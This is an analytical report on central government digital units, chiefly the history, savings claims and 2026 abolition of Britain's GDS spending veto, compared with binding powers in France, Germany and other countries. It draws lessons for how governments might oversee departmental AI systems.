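# Lessons from central government digital agencies for overseeing AI across departments

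## Why governments set up central digital units

A central digital unit is a team at the centre of a government that sets technology standards for departments and may also build services for them or approve their spending. Britain set up the best-known one, the Government Digital Service (GDS), in 2011. The United States, Australia, Canada and others followed within a few years, and some governments gave the centre power to stop a department from starting a project. Governments now want a similar body for artificial intelligence, one that knows which AI systems departments use and can hold them all to the same standards. Such bodies are new, but digital units have existed for about fifteen years, and in that time ministers have granted vetoes and later withdrawn them.

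### Why departments buy technology separately

A British department is close to a self-contained organisation. It has its own minister, who answers to Parliament for what goes wrong there. Parliament authorises its money each year through a document called an Estimate. Under the finance ministry's spending rules (HM Treasury, 2026), the department's accounting officer is responsible for that Estimate. This senior official is personally answerable to Parliament for the department's use of public money, and appears as a witness before the Committee of Public Accounts, a committee of MPs that examines spending. Under the rules in the UK government's *Public spending*, accounting officers are also expected to approve significant projects personally and in advance.

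Nobody in this chain answers for the government as a whole. An accounting officer who buys a sign-in system that suits her own department's users has done her job, even if ten other departments have bought one too. If she joins a shared system instead, she depends on colleagues she cannot instruct, and she may have to explain to MPs if it fails. Fragmentation, in which departments choose, buy and run technology separately until their systems duplicate each other or cannot work together, can therefore arise without anybody being careless.

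The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on a survey of 120 public organisations, gives the fullest picture of how fragmented the country's digital services are. The British public sector, including the health service, police and local councils, spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employs nearly 100,000 digital and data staff. In 2021 central government had 44 accounts and ways for people to prove who they were, and 190 services for checking what a user was allowed to do. NHS England used around 50 systems for managing contacts with the public. The environment department ran four nearly identical services for trade in agricultural food because the policies behind them differed slightly. Twelve departments bought Google products through seven resellers and missed volume discounts of about 10%. A person moving home had to contact ten organisations.

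A UK government review traced these problems to five causes. Leaders gain little in pay or promotion from making services digital or reliable. Public bodies are independent and have few ways to contract services from each other, so the review calls fragmentation "a feature of the system". Nobody measures digital performance consistently, and there was no full record of outdated systems in central government. Public bodies pay less than the private sector, and headcount limits lead them to use contractors. New programmes get funding more easily than the upkeep of old ones. The review found that the central digital teams had achieved real successes, but that inconsistent senior support, uneven funding and a focus on central departments had limited their reach.

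The review calls for some caution because the science and technology secretary, who commissioned it, then ran the department that housed GDS and so had a stake in the case for a stronger centre. Many of its figures are also survey answers or estimates, though its counts of duplicate systems are harder to dispute. Other countries have similar problems. *Digital governments at a turning point*, from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, reports that governments have invested in many of the right foundations but that these often fail to work as one system.

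### From outsourcing to the first units

Outsourcing, along with fragmentation, helps explain why the units appeared when they did. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) traces the history of outsourcing through more than 45 interviews with officials and technology leaders in Britain, the United States and Australia. From the 1980s governments contracted out their computing, sometimes whole departments of it, to systems integrators, the large firms that build and run custom systems. Agencies lost the staff who could have judged what they were buying. The largest British contract, Aspire, went to Capgemini and Fujitsu in 2004. It was worth £10 billion, lasted 18 years after extensions and accounted for 84% of the tax authority's technology spending. Integrators had little reason to move services online quickly, and by 2009 only 0.5% of the social security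 department's dealings with the public took place online.

By 2011, government computing in Britain cost more than £16 billion a year. A parliamentary committee's report that year, "Government and IT — a Recipe for Rip-Offs", blamed a lack of expertise, weak central governance and dependence on a few big suppliers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) also began work in 2011, under Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government. Its first director, Mike Bracken, came from the *Guardian* newspaper.

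Clarke's *Digital government units* (2019), the first systematic account of these units, defines them as dedicated in-house teams of digital experts at the centre of government rather than inside one department. They release early versions and improve them with users, break large contracts into smaller ones, and build common components that many departments can reuse. Mergel's *Digital service teams in government* (2019) instead emphasises a "third space" between the central office of the chief information officer, who traditionally runs government computing, and the IT teams of individual departments.

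Mergel interviewed 75 people in and around eight such teams and found that governments had set them up for different reasons. Large failures prompted the British and American units. The American ones, the US Digital Service and 18F, date from 2014 and grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that collapsed at launch. Italy and Canada had no comparable disaster and copied the British and American example, while Estonia and Denmark had chosen earlier to rely on their own capacity. The model spread through people as well as documents. Maude promoted it abroad, and former GDS leaders founded Public Digital, a consultancy that advised other governments on setting up units.

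Central digital units spread faster than evidence that they worked. Mergel states that the study's interviews cannot show how well the teams perform. Clarke, who worked from public documents on six units and five interviews inside GDS, judged the evidence base "shallow". GDS claimed to have saved £1.7 billion in 2014. But in 2017 the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that of 25 services GDS had chosen as showpieces, 12 would recover their development costs within ten years and ten would not. Studies also disagree about what counts as a digital unit. Clarke treats Estonia, a world leader in online services, as a country that succeeded without one, whereas Mergel includes the office of Estonia's chief information officer among the teams studied. Whether digital units "work" therefore depends partly on which bodies are counted, and it is probably more useful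 to compare the powers units had over departments than to rely on their names.

### What a unit may do to a department

The weakest power a digital unit can have is to give advice, often with practical help. A department invites the unit in, and the unit controls the design of that one project. 18F charged for its time, like a consultancy inside government. A founder of the Canadian Digital Service told Mergel that the team was "more of a voluntary mechanism" and lacked the "sticks" that others had.

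Published standards go further, though how far depends on what happens to departments that ignore them. Clarke notes that the American teams described their web design standards as "not a requirement", while GDS wrote that departments "must" set up a performance dashboard to pass an assessment. GDS could insist on this because departments had to meet its standards to get funding.

Central digital units influence departments by building shared platforms, such as a single publishing system or sign-in, and offering them to all departments. GOV.UK, the single British government website, replaced 1,882 separate sites within three years. The UK government expects its newer common sign-in, One Login, to bring about £1.75 billion in benefits over five years on an investment of about £305 million. However, departments don't have to use a platform just because it is offered. Several found Verify, an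 earlier identity service, hard to adopt and kept developing their own.

Controlling budgets gives the centre more power over projects, because a project cannot begin without funding. Japan's Digital Agency, for example, allocates investment funds to ministries. According to the OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* (2026), the lead digital body provides financial support for projects in 24 of the 36 member countries with data.

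Spending approval goes further still, because a department that already has the budget may not commit it until the centre agrees. According to the UK government's *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), Britain had such a rule, known as a spending control, until 1 April 2026, when a duty to share lists of planned projects replaced it. The OECD reports that the lead body approves digital projects in 28 of 36 countries, up from 22 of 33 in 2023. Half of that increase comes from Greece, the Slovak Republic and Switzerland, which supplied no data in 2023. The OECD table doesn't show how large a project must be to need approval or how often approval is refused, and it still counts Britain among the 28.

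The strongest power, stopping a system that is already running, seems to be rare. The OECD lists five responsibilities of lead digital bodies: setting priorities, managing the case for a project's value, approving projects, helping to fund projects and ordering outside reviews. Switching off a live system is not one of the five. Most countries still focus oversight on approval at the start, and officials seldom return to a risk assessment once delivery has begun.

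Seven countries show how far apart practice is.

| Country | Unit | Founded | Strongest power held |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government Digital Service | 2011 | Approval of spending, until April 2026 |
| United States | US Digital Service and 18F | 2014 | Advice and practical help |
| Australia | Digital Transformation Agency | 2015, as the Digital Transformation Office | Approval of projects, with staged funding for riskier ones |
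| Canada | Canadian Digital Service | 2017 | Advice and practical help |
| France | Interministerial Digital Directorate (DINUM) | 2019 | Binding opinion, without which a large project may not start |
| Japan | Digital Agency | 2021 | Approval of projects, backed by central budgeting |
| Germany | Federal digital ministry | 2025 | Consent requirement for major IT spending |

Clarke gives two reasons to hesitate before giving a central digital unit the strongest powers available. The first is that departments may resent it. British departments challenged GDS's spending control, rejected its platforms and fed recurring rumours of its abolition. GDS was partly responsible for this, and in 2013 a communications manager in one department said GDS staff were "not troubled by the twin demons of modesty and humility". The second reason is constitutional. In a parliamentary system a minister may have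 to resign over a failed service, and if a central team designed that service or forced a choice of technology, it is unclear who is to blame. That is a fair reason for a minister to resist a central veto. New Zealand's chief technology officer argued that his country had progressed further than some of its peers because it had relied on collaboration among agencies rather than on strong central powers.

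### Three pressures on a central unit

Governments set up central digital units because departments are fragmented, but that fragmentation also weakens the units over time. Departments keep their own budgets and lines of accountability after a unit opens, so each still has the motive and the means to act independently.

Vendor capture occurs when suppliers in effect decide what the government buys, on what terms and how it judges the result. A government without expertise falls into it by default, even without corruption, and remains there through lock-in, when leaving a supplier would cost too much or take too long. In 2023 the British public sector spent £14.5 billion, or 55% of its digital budget, on contractors, consultants and managed services, and less than 20% on permanent staff. Only 28% of leaders in a UK government survey thought their organisation could properly monitor its suppliers.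 Councils buy their children's social care systems from three main providers and keep each system for a median of ten years. Governments set up digital units partly to fix this problem, but Margetts and Dunleavy conclude that governments still depend on the old integrators and now also depend on the Silicon Valley firms that supply cloud computing and AI. Clarke also cites reports that technology lobbyists disparaged the units' work to win back contracts.

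Political turnover means any change of minister, government or departmental boundaries that takes away a unit's sponsor, home department or powers. In GDS's early days, officials feared that a reshuffle that moved Maude would be enough to end it. GDS still faces this risk. In July 2026 the British government broke up its science and technology department, moved GDS to the culture department and made the Cabinet Office responsible for AI adoption in the public sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

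### What AI adds

Overseeing AI across departments involves registering the systems in use, with their purposes and risks; testing whether they perform as their owners expect, including for the people they might treat unfairly; approving or refusing them before they affect real cases; and monitoring them afterwards, because performance can slip. The workload is already large. The UK government listed 142 current or planned uses of AI in just four departments. Many only draft text or search documents, but 11 make predictions, seven look for fraud and seven sort cases by priority, and an error in these uses affects a particular person. Just 8% of AI projects could show measurable benefits, and 16% had forecast their costs.

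The record of central digital units is relevant to overseeing AI because an AI body would deal with the same departments, budgets and accountable officials, and often the same suppliers. The comparison is weak because digital units mainly protected public money and the quality of services, where savings can at least be counted, while an AI body has to prevent harm to people, which is much harder to measure. An AI system can also change after approval, when a supplier updates the model, and a tool may cost too little for a spending rule to apply.

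## How Britain's central veto on digital spending worked, and why it ended in 2026

Britain's spending control began as an emergency measure. In May 2010, the new coalition government froze IT spending above £1 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The impact of government's ICT savings initiatives* (2013). Departments could not sign, extend or change an IT contract without the agreement of Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office. His officials reviewed central government's IT projects and stopped or changed the ones they thought wasteful. Maude later recalled in *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls* (2021) that most people had expected the controls to be temporary. The freeze instead became a standing rule that lasted almost sixteen years.

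### The early control

The rule became more systematic within months. According to the Cabinet Office's *HMG spending moratoria ICT November 2010 to December 2012*, departments needed permission for any IT spending over £5 million, and for anything over £1 million on systems for finance, personnel or procurement. The rule covered contract extensions, pilots and feasibility studies as well as new contracts, which closed off the easiest ways to start a project without permission.

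The IT Reform Group, a team of five in the Cabinet Office, examined the requests, and the minister made the final decision. Between September 2011 and September 2012 the team handled about 180 business cases, covering about £5 billion of spending over the projects' lifetimes. The National Audit Office looked at 31 finished cases and found that the team took 40 days on average to get a request to the minister, and more than 90 days in a quarter of cases. Some departments lost time and money while they waited. The auditors also found little follow-up after a decision, and the team told them that some bodies were not complying. In December 2012 the Cabinet Office merged the team into GDS, which ran the control from then on.

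GDS also used the control to enforce its standards, which is why the limits were so low for anything the public would use. Even a cheap online form can frustrate many people if it is badly designed.

| Date | Spending that needed central approval | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | New IT spending over £1 million | Cabinet Office minister |
| November 2010 | IT over £5 million, or over £1 million for administrative systems | Cabinet Office minister, advised by officials |
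| March 2017 | Technology over £5 million, digital services over £100,000, and public websites, apps and online transactions at any cost | GDS, with the minister deciding on technology over £5 million |
| October 2025 | Public-facing services over £100,000, other digital spending over £1 million | Departmental or GDS boards, with a minister deciding the most contentious cases |
| April 2026 | Spending above the department's Treasury limit, or of an unusual kind | Treasury, advised by GDS |

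### How a department applied

The final rules appear in the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6*, which GDS last updated in October 2025. They applied to central government organisations and covered staff and routine upkeep as well as new projects. A department had to apply if a project's likely cost over its whole life was above the thresholds, even if it was asking for only a small first part of the money. Spending on the government's high-grade encryption needed approval whatever the amount.

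A department that wanted to spend, say, £3 million on an online licence application entered the project in a service called Get Approval to Spend, up to a year before it expected to spend any money. The service automatically scored the project as high, medium or low for risk and importance. Low-risk projects, mostly routine purchases, needed no further check from GDS. GDS helped assess the rest, except for medium-risk projects in departments with earned autonomy, a status for those with good checks of their own. Assurers, officials who checked projects from outside the project team, then rated the project "assure" if it met the standards and looked likely to succeed, "monitor" if it had problems to fix, or "control" if it was novel, complex or contentious enough to need a closer look.

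The department's assurance board, or GDS for riskier cases, then approved the request, approved it with conditions or rejected it. Conditions could include passing an assessment against GDS's design standard, and the team had to meet them before it next applied. A team whose request was rejected could come back with more detail or a different plan. GDS sent the most contentious cases to a panel led by a Cabinet Office minister.

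On a plain reading of the rules, the licence project could also need seven separate approvals before it went live. The team needed one for its outline business case, and one for an earlier strategic case if it wanted to spend money at that stage. It needed one before inviting bids from suppliers and another before awarding the contract. The other three came at the start of each phase of development: research into the problem, a prototype, and a working version for real users. GDS promised each answer within 28 days, but the clock started only when GDS was satisfied that it had enough information, and it stopped whenever GDS asked a question.

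### From veto to shared list

GDS began to loosen the control about ten years before it ended. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) explains why. Departments were sending about 500 requests a year to a team of eight, and often sent them late. Of the projects that applied at the full business case stage in 2016–17, 40% had never come to GDS before. By that stage a department has usually settled on a solution and often on a type of supplier, so a reviewer can change little.

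GDS therefore tried a different method, the pipeline, in which a department shared a list of its planned and current projects so that GDS could look 18 months ahead and choose where to get involved. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the country's largest IT estate, joined the pilot in April 2017. In an article published by GDS, the department estimated that the new process had saved its teams thousands of hours, though it had an obvious interest in lighter checks. By 2018 GDS was promoting the pipeline as its general model, although taking part seems to have been voluntary.

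In 2020 ministers asked Maude, who had left government, to review the controls he had introduced. He accepted that pipelines were useful but did not think they could replace a decision made when a department commits money. He suspected that the softer approach had led departments to think the controls would soon end, and that this had contributed to weaker compliance after 2016. He recommended thresholds of £1 million for IT and £100,000 for digital spending. Version 6 used both thresholds but kept earned autonomy, which he had called a mistake. His review may have slowed the loosening of the controls, but did not reverse it.

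In November 2025, alongside the Budget, the government decided to abolish the control. *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) set out the plan to remove it together with similar central controls on commercial contracts, property and contractors' pay. The paper came from the Office for Value for Money, a unit that worked with the Treasury on government spending. The digital control ended on 1 April 2026.

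The UK government's Digital Assurance Playbook describes what replaced the central veto. A department must list on a shared pipeline any digital project that may cost more than £5 million over its whole life, including ideas that have no budget yet. The entry contains only basic information, which GDS and the Treasury can see. The department then runs its own checks and decides whether to go ahead. GDS can challenge a project, offer specialists, or point out that another department is building the same thing, but it cannot block the project.

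The Treasury still has to approve spending above a department's delegated authority limit, the most it may spend without asking. These limits are much higher than the old digital thresholds. In November 2025 the day-to-day spending limit was £30 million at the education department, £150 million at the tax authority and £800 million at the defence ministry, and the Treasury planned to raise most departments' limits for 2026–27. In March 2026 the tax authority needed central approval for a £1 million IT system, but a month later it could approve one costing over a hundred times as much without asking anyone outside the department.

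The Treasury also has to approve spending of any size that it considers novel, contentious or repercussive. Spending is novel if the organisation has no experience of it, contentious if it might draw criticism from Parliament or the press, and repercussive if it could set an expensive precedent for other public bodies. The playbook's example of novel spending is AI in an organisation that has no expertise in introducing it. The rule could catch some AI projects that cost very little, but only if somebody recognises that a project is novel and tells the Treasury.

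The centre lost information as well as power. Under version 6, departments had to report public-facing projects from £100,000 and other digital projects from £1 million. GDS now sees projects only from £5 million, unless a department chooses to list smaller ones. In exchange, the Treasury expects to see more of what happens inside departments. *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a Treasury letter to accounting officers, tells them to expect more Treasury participation in their internal committees. If a department manages its money badly or withholds information, the Treasury can offer it support, bring back some controls temporarily, or in the worst cases reopen its budget settlement. The Treasury can therefore restore the veto for one department without restoring it for all, though nobody yet knows how willing it will be to do so.

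### How GDS counted its savings

GDS reported that the control saved £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016. The yearly figures were uneven: £145 million in 2011–12, £290 million in 2012–13, £91 million in 2013–14, £391 million in 2014–15 and £339 million in 2015–16.

The National Audit Office's *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2014) describes how GDS calculated savings. GDS subtracted the forecast it eventually approved from the one the department first submitted. If a department asked for £20 million and got approval for £14 million, GDS recorded a saving of £6 million, whatever the project went on to cost. When a project was cancelled, GDS counted its forecast cost as a saving, less any short-term cancellation costs.

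The figure therefore measures changes in plans. The National Audit Office's *The 2012-13 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2013) warned that this made it less certain that the savings would ever appear. Reported savings would also rise, even if nothing else changed, if departments learned that GDS would cut their bids and asked for more to begin with. There is no evidence on how often this happened, but Maude, who was in charge of the controls for five years, wrote that departments learned to game the controls.

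Some of the savings were also short-lived. The National Audit Office examined a sample of the control's savings for 2011–12 and judged that 41% were likely to recur every year. Another 58% came from spending that GDS's predecessors had stopped that year, for example by approving a contract extension for six months instead of twelve, but that a department could ask for again. The Treasury didn't reduce a department's budget when the centre trimmed a project, so the department could spend the difference on something else. That might still benefit the public, but it doesn't reduce government spending.

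The auditors found mistakes in the sums too. In many cases in 2013–14 GDS had not followed its own method, and in one it had left out the cost of software support for the option it approved. Before publishing the total, GDS corrected the errors that the auditors had found. Still, the National Audit Office concluded in 2013 that the control had been a powerful lever for making departments save money, and it found proper evidence for most of the savings it tested that year. The £1.3 billion is probably best read as a rough upper estimate of what the control cut from departments' planned spending.

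Nearly all of it came from large projects. The 2017 audit compared where GDS staff spent their time with where the savings came from.

| Size of request | Share of GDS staff time, April 2014 to October 2016 | Share of reported savings, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1 million | 47% | 1% |
| £1 million to £5 million | 23% | 2% |
| £5 million to £50 million | 26% | 29% |
| £50 million or more | 4% | 67% |

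On these figures, GDS could have stopped checking everything below £5 million and lost 3% of the savings while freeing 70% of its staff's time. This is a strong argument for a higher threshold but a weaker one for the reform the government chose. The 2026 rules also removed the central check on many projects between £5 million and £50 million, because most departments' Treasury limits are above £50 million. Projects in that range produced 29% of the savings. Savings may also be the wrong measure for the smallest requests. Many were for online services, where GDS mainly checked whether the service would be easy to use and work with others.

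The savings from GDS's controls are easy to confuse with the much larger figures ministers often quoted for a wider programme. The UK government's *FY14/15 Technical Note* gives total efficiency savings of £10 billion for 2012–13 and £14.3 billion for 2013–14. Maude and the chancellor, George Osborne, together announced the second figure, which was measured against spending in 2009–10. It included £2.4 billion from having fewer civil servants, £2.3 billion from changes to public sector pensions, and £91 million, less than 1%, from GDS's controls.

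A figure of £1.7 billion for 2014–15 is a closer measure of the savings from GDS's own work, but it still covers much more than the spending control. According to the Government Digital Service's *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015), it included savings that departments made by building digital services and using technology better. GDS attributed just over £600 million of the total to its own work, and £391 million to the spending control.

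Maude argues that the savings figures were rigorous enough to survive scrutiny by outside experts. That is fair for the programme as a whole, since the National Audit Office found strong methods behind nine of the 14 categories in 2013–14. But it found weaker methods behind the other five, which included GDS's controls.

### What the approvals cost

The main argument for abolishing the veto is that approvals took too long. The Office for Value for Money's 2025 report gave the example of HMRC, the tax authority, which was replacing its back-office systems and changing how it deals with taxpayers through eight linked programmes. Central officials considered each programme separately, and together the eight went through up to 40 approval and assurance points. Three ministers in different departments had to agree, as well as HMRC's own minister. After one technology programme finished negotiating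 with its supplier, it waited at least two months before it could award the contract.

The 40 approvals work out at about five per programme. They cover every central body with a say, including the Treasury, the commercial function and the authority that oversees major projects, and the Office for Value for Money does not say how many belonged to GDS. The National Audit Office observed in 2017 that GDS generally met its own deadlines, but that the whole process could still be long because other approvals came before and after. The HMRC case is therefore good evidence that Britain had too many separate approvals, but much weaker evidence that the digital one was a mistake.

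Delay may force a department to keep an old system running while it waits to replace it, and suppliers may charge more because they expect the government to be slow. Central officials also tended to get involved after the important choices had been made, so they could hold up a project without improving it much. The Office for Value for Money expects HMRC to face two approval points under the new rules and to save at least two months, because negotiations and approvals can run in parallel. That saving would depend on departments not replacing the old central checks with new ones of their own, and the Office's report says that some departments' internal processes are already slow and repetitive.

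The other main piece of evidence is that GDS rarely objected. It received about 2,400 cases between January and October 2025, roughly 12 every working day. It approved about 1,900 of them (79%) without conditions, including 757 in a day or less.

### Why GDS approved most requests

The Office for Value for Money reads these figures as a sign that the control had become redundant. Experts in a department approved a project, and then experts in the same field at the centre approved it again, which the Office calls the "double tick". It compares this with another central control, on contractors who cost more than £1,000 a day. In 2024 the Cabinet Office received 246 of those requests and approved all of them, at most asking for more information first.

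The digital figures are less clear. Four-fifths of cases passed without conditions, but about 500 in ten months did not. The published figures don't show how many of these GDS rejected, how many it approved with conditions, how many were still waiting for an answer, or how much money was involved. These gaps matter because a few large cases produced most of the benefit in the past. In 2015–16, two-thirds of the savings came from requests of £50 million or more, which took up only 4% of the team's time. A control of that kind could be worth having even if almost every request were approved.

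The count also mixes different kinds of case. Under version 6, departments had to record low-risk purchases but didn't need GDS to check them, so these probably passed quickly. They may also explain much of the growth in numbers. Departments sent GDS about 500 requests a year in the mid-2010s and nearly six times as many in 2025, after the threshold for ordinary technology had fallen from £5 million to £1 million. Many of the 757 quick approvals were probably routine renewals that the rules should never have covered. That would justify a higher threshold or a better filter, but it is weak evidence about whether GDS was useful on the harder cases.

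A high approval rate might also mean that the veto was working, because departments that expect the centre to reject bad projects will stop submitting them. There is some evidence of this deterrence from the early years. Chief information officers told the National Audit Office in 2012 that the control had made their departments more disciplined about planning and had shown them projects in their own agencies that they hadn't known about. Maude also argues from experience that departments listen to advice more readily if they know the adviser can stop them.

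However, these interviews involved only a handful of officials, and they took place when the control was new and a powerful minister was enforcing it personally. By Maude's own account, departments in later years sometimes asked for approval after they had committed the money, or so late that a minister could hardly refuse, and some split projects into pieces to stay below the thresholds. The control probably did deter departments in 2012, but these ways around it had probably weakened the deterrent by 2025.

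The explanation that best fits the Office for Value for Money's account is that departments had learned to apply the standards themselves. GDS spent years helping them hire specialists and set up assurance boards, and the report attributes the quick approvals to checks that departments had already done. There is some reason to believe this. GDS completed 283 assessments against its design standard between April 2014 and December 2016, and only 66% ended in a pass, so a second check was clearly finding problems then. The 79% approval rate in 2025 looks like an improvement, but it covers requests for money, many of them routine, rather than assessments against a standard.

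In the same year, the *State of digital government review* found duplication across departments, which makes it harder to believe that they had learned everything. They may have learned to run a good project without learning to avoid building what another department already has.

It is also unclear whether departments will keep checking their projects well without the rule that required it. Version 6 required each department to have an assurance function, and a department that ran it well could earn lighter checks from GDS. Under the UK government's playbook, departments should still check their projects but can design the process themselves. The playbook also warns that project teams may assume the end of the central control means internal checks are no longer needed. If departments cut back their boards over the next few years, that will suggest the boards existed mainly to satisfy GDS,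 whereas keeping them will make a much stronger case that the central check had come to duplicate the departments' own.

### Who answers for the money

The case for abolition was about responsibility as well as delay. The Office for Value for Money argued that central approvals had diluted the accounting officer's duty to answer personally to Parliament. If the department's board, GDS and a Cabinet Office minister have all approved a system that later fails, it is hard for MPs to establish who made the decision, because the accounting officer can point to the centre's approval and the centre can say it relied on the department's information. Under the new rules, a project below the Treasury limit has one owner. The HM Treasury letter of April 2026 says that "the greater part of responsibility" for good spending will sit with departments and their accounting officers.

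Several people with experience of government agreed. Lord Macpherson, who used to run the Treasury, wrote that the growth of central controls had "weakened accountability", and Oliver Letwin, who had been a minister alongside Maude, welcomed the reform. The Office for Value for Money printed their comments in its own report, so they are not a balanced sample. The report gives no example of MPs failing to hold an official responsible because GDS had approved a project. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for delay is much stronger than the evidence for blurred responsibility.

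Maude thinks there was little accountability for the controls to dilute. The Committee of Public Accounts examines spending long after it happens, often when the official in charge has moved to another job. He considers permanent secretaries, who run departments and usually serve as their accounting officers, "remarkably immune" from being held to account while money is being spent, and he introduced the controls partly to change that. He also objected to an internal document that promised departments that the controls did not affect their operational independence. He considered this plainly false, since a spending control is meant to tell departments how they may spend money. He wanted the government to admit openly that the controls limited departments' independence and to treat evasion as a disciplinary matter.

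Maude also argued that a department's head of technology who reports only to its leaders may have to compromise on professional judgement to please them. Reporting to a senior expert at the centre as well gives that person some protection. He says many specialists welcomed the arrangement, which he had not expected.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Maude was reviewing a system he had built. The Office for Value for Money worked in partnership with the Treasury, and the reform moved the remaining approvals into the Treasury. Maude describes the Treasury as at best ambivalent about controls run by another department. He had warned against moving approvals there, arguing that finance ministries tend to ask whether a department has a budget for something and lose interest in how well it then spends the money.

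The disagreement is easier to settle by considering the control's two jobs separately. The reformers have the better case on the first, judging whether an individual project is well designed. A department with good staff knows its own users and systems, and a second team of similar experts will seldom add enough to justify weeks of waiting. If a department lacks good staff, the centre can help more by lending some than by reviewing paperwork.

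Maude has the better case on preventing duplication, because skill inside a department doesn't give it a reason to consider what other departments already have. The Treasury answers that accounting officers must judge value for money for the Exchequer as a whole, and must tell other departments about costs a policy would impose on them. But its letter also says these duties are not new. Accounting officers already had them while departments were building up so many duplicate systems.

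The control didn't prevent duplication either. In 2021, after it had been in place for ten years, central government still had dozens of overlapping accounts and identity checks. Maude could reply that GDS had been enforcing the control less strictly since 2016, and that departments set up many of those systems before it existed. Even so, anyone who wants to bring the veto back has to explain why it did so little about duplication, the problem that most needed a central body. One reason may be that GDS spent nearly half its reviewing time on requests for less than £1 million.

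### What data would decide between them

Most of the figures needed to judge the control either don't exist or have never been published. The most useful record would show, for each request, the original plan, the changes GDS asked for, and what the project eventually cost and delivered. The National Audit Office recommended in 2013 that the Cabinet Office compare its estimated savings with actual spending. Officials mostly declined, because actual figures arrived only after they had announced each year's savings. The government stopped publishing the annual savings figures after 2015–16. When it abolished the control in 2025, it had a recent count of cases but no recent estimate of savings.

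GDS's records should still show what happened to the 500 or so cases in 2025 that it didn't approve outright. The control was close to redundant if its conditions mostly asked for more paperwork, but not if they made departments drop a duplicate system or shorten a bad contract. An unusual number of requests just below £1 million or £100,000 would suggest that departments were splitting or trimming projects to avoid review. To measure the harm from delays, researchers would need to know how many days each project spent waiting for GDS alone, with no other approval outstanding. The 28-day target can't show this, since the clock stopped whenever GDS asked a question.

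The reform makes a better test possible. Treasury limits differ widely between departments, so projects of the same size now need central approval in one department and not in another. Researchers could compare how soon similar projects on both sides of that line started, how far they went over budget and whether they duplicated something that already existed. If projects without a central check started sooner and turned out no worse, that would support the Office for Value for Money, while more overruns or duplication would support Maude. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because the Treasury considers how well a department manages its money when it sets the limit.

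The new pipeline will supply only part of the data for this, because it leaves out projects below £5 million and GDS has yet to add the feature that will record how services perform after launch. A body that approves AI systems could avoid this gap by recording, from its first case, what it asked a department to change and what happened afterwards. It would need those records even more than GDS did, because GDS could at least subtract one spending forecast from another, whereas nobody submits a forecast of how many people an AI system will treat unfairly.

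## Binding powers in France, Germany, Japan and Australia

In the spring of 2026, Britain gave up its central veto and Germany applied its new one to a whole federal budget for the first time. France decided in November to make its centre's digital tools compulsory for ministries. In Japan and Australia, the centre steps in when a ministry asks for money. The powers also differ in what happens if the centre does nothing. A British project had to wait until GDS answered, whereas a German one can go ahead if the digital ministry does not respond within 28 days.

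### France: one opinion before the start

A French ministry must submit any planned digital project costing more than €9 million to the interministerial digital directorate, DINUM. Under a decree of 25 October 2019, DINUM's director has about a month to issue a binding opinion (*avis conforme*), and the project can't start if the director objects.

The arrangement is much simpler than the British one was. A French ministry could build a £3 million online service without asking DINUM for an opinion. The high threshold keeps the number of cases down, so DINUM has a better chance of studying each one, but it also excludes cheap systems, including many AI tools.

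The Netherlands has a milder version. Dutch ministries must submit projects with an IT component above €5 million to an advisory council, and may not start or continue them without its assessment, according to *IT-Zustimmungsvorbehalt des Bundesdigitalministeriums* (Birkenmaier, Mahendran and Heumann, 2025). The ministry must also send the assessment to parliament. The council only advises, so any pressure to follow its advice has to come from MPs.

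An opinion given at the start of a project does little if the project goes wrong later. The Court of Accounts, France's public auditor, found that the education ministry had spent about €400 million on Sirhen, a staff-management system that it began in 2007 and abandoned in 2018. The central unit gained the power to issue binding opinions in 2014, seven years after Sirhen began. Earlier that year, the government had stopped most of a national payroll system after the head of the central unit reviewed it at ministers' special request. By then, the system had cost almost €350 million, according to the Court. The review probably achieved more than any opinion on the original plans could have, because there were years of results to examine.

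### France from 2027: compulsory tools

On 1 January 2027 DINUM becomes a new body, Ariane, whose full title translates as the state's reference authority for artificial intelligence and digital technology. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026) quotes the main provisions of the decree of 26 November 2026 that creates Ariane. SFEIR is an IT consultancy and wrote the article partly with AI, so it is a weaker source than the decree.

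The binding opinion probably survives, because it is in the part of the 2019 decree on the state's information systems in general. The new decree adds an article to that part and repeals the part that organised DINUM. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems in public administration* also reports that Ariane takes over DINUM's responsibilities, although SFEIR notes that a separate directorate for public services will inherit some of them.

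Under the added article, Ariane's director will draw up a list of shared infrastructure and digital services that state bodies will have to use for the needs they cover. A ministry that wants to keep its own tool must ask for an exemption and give reasons. The director grants one if the shared tool can't meet the ministry's requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. Exemptions last for a limited time and may come with a plan for moving to the shared tool. On this wording, a ministry can't get an exemption just because its own tool is cheaper or its staff prefer it.

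This deals with duplication much more directly than the British control did, because a ministry will have to justify being different.

The official who supplies the tools also decides which are compulsory and rules on requests for exemptions. The danger is that this official has a reason to refuse exemptions even when the shared tool is poor. Ministries will probably argue that a shared tool doesn't cover their need, since they would then not have to use it. Ariane had published no list by late November, so nobody yet knows how hard the director will push ministries to use the shared tools.

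Ariane's power to make tools compulsory applies to shared services, not to how ministries use AI. For example, it could require every ministry to use the same AI assistant, but it could not decide whether a ministry may use that assistant to sort asylum claims. Its remit also excludes classified systems.

### Germany: consent built into the budget

On 6 May 2025, the day he became chancellor, Friedrich Merz reorganised the German government by decree. The *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (the federal law gazette), creates a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation. A single sentence in one of its last sections gives the ministry a veto by requiring its consent for all "essential" IT spending by the direct federal administration. The decree leaves the details to a later agreement. It also gives the ministry the lead on carrying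 out the EU's AI Act in Germany.

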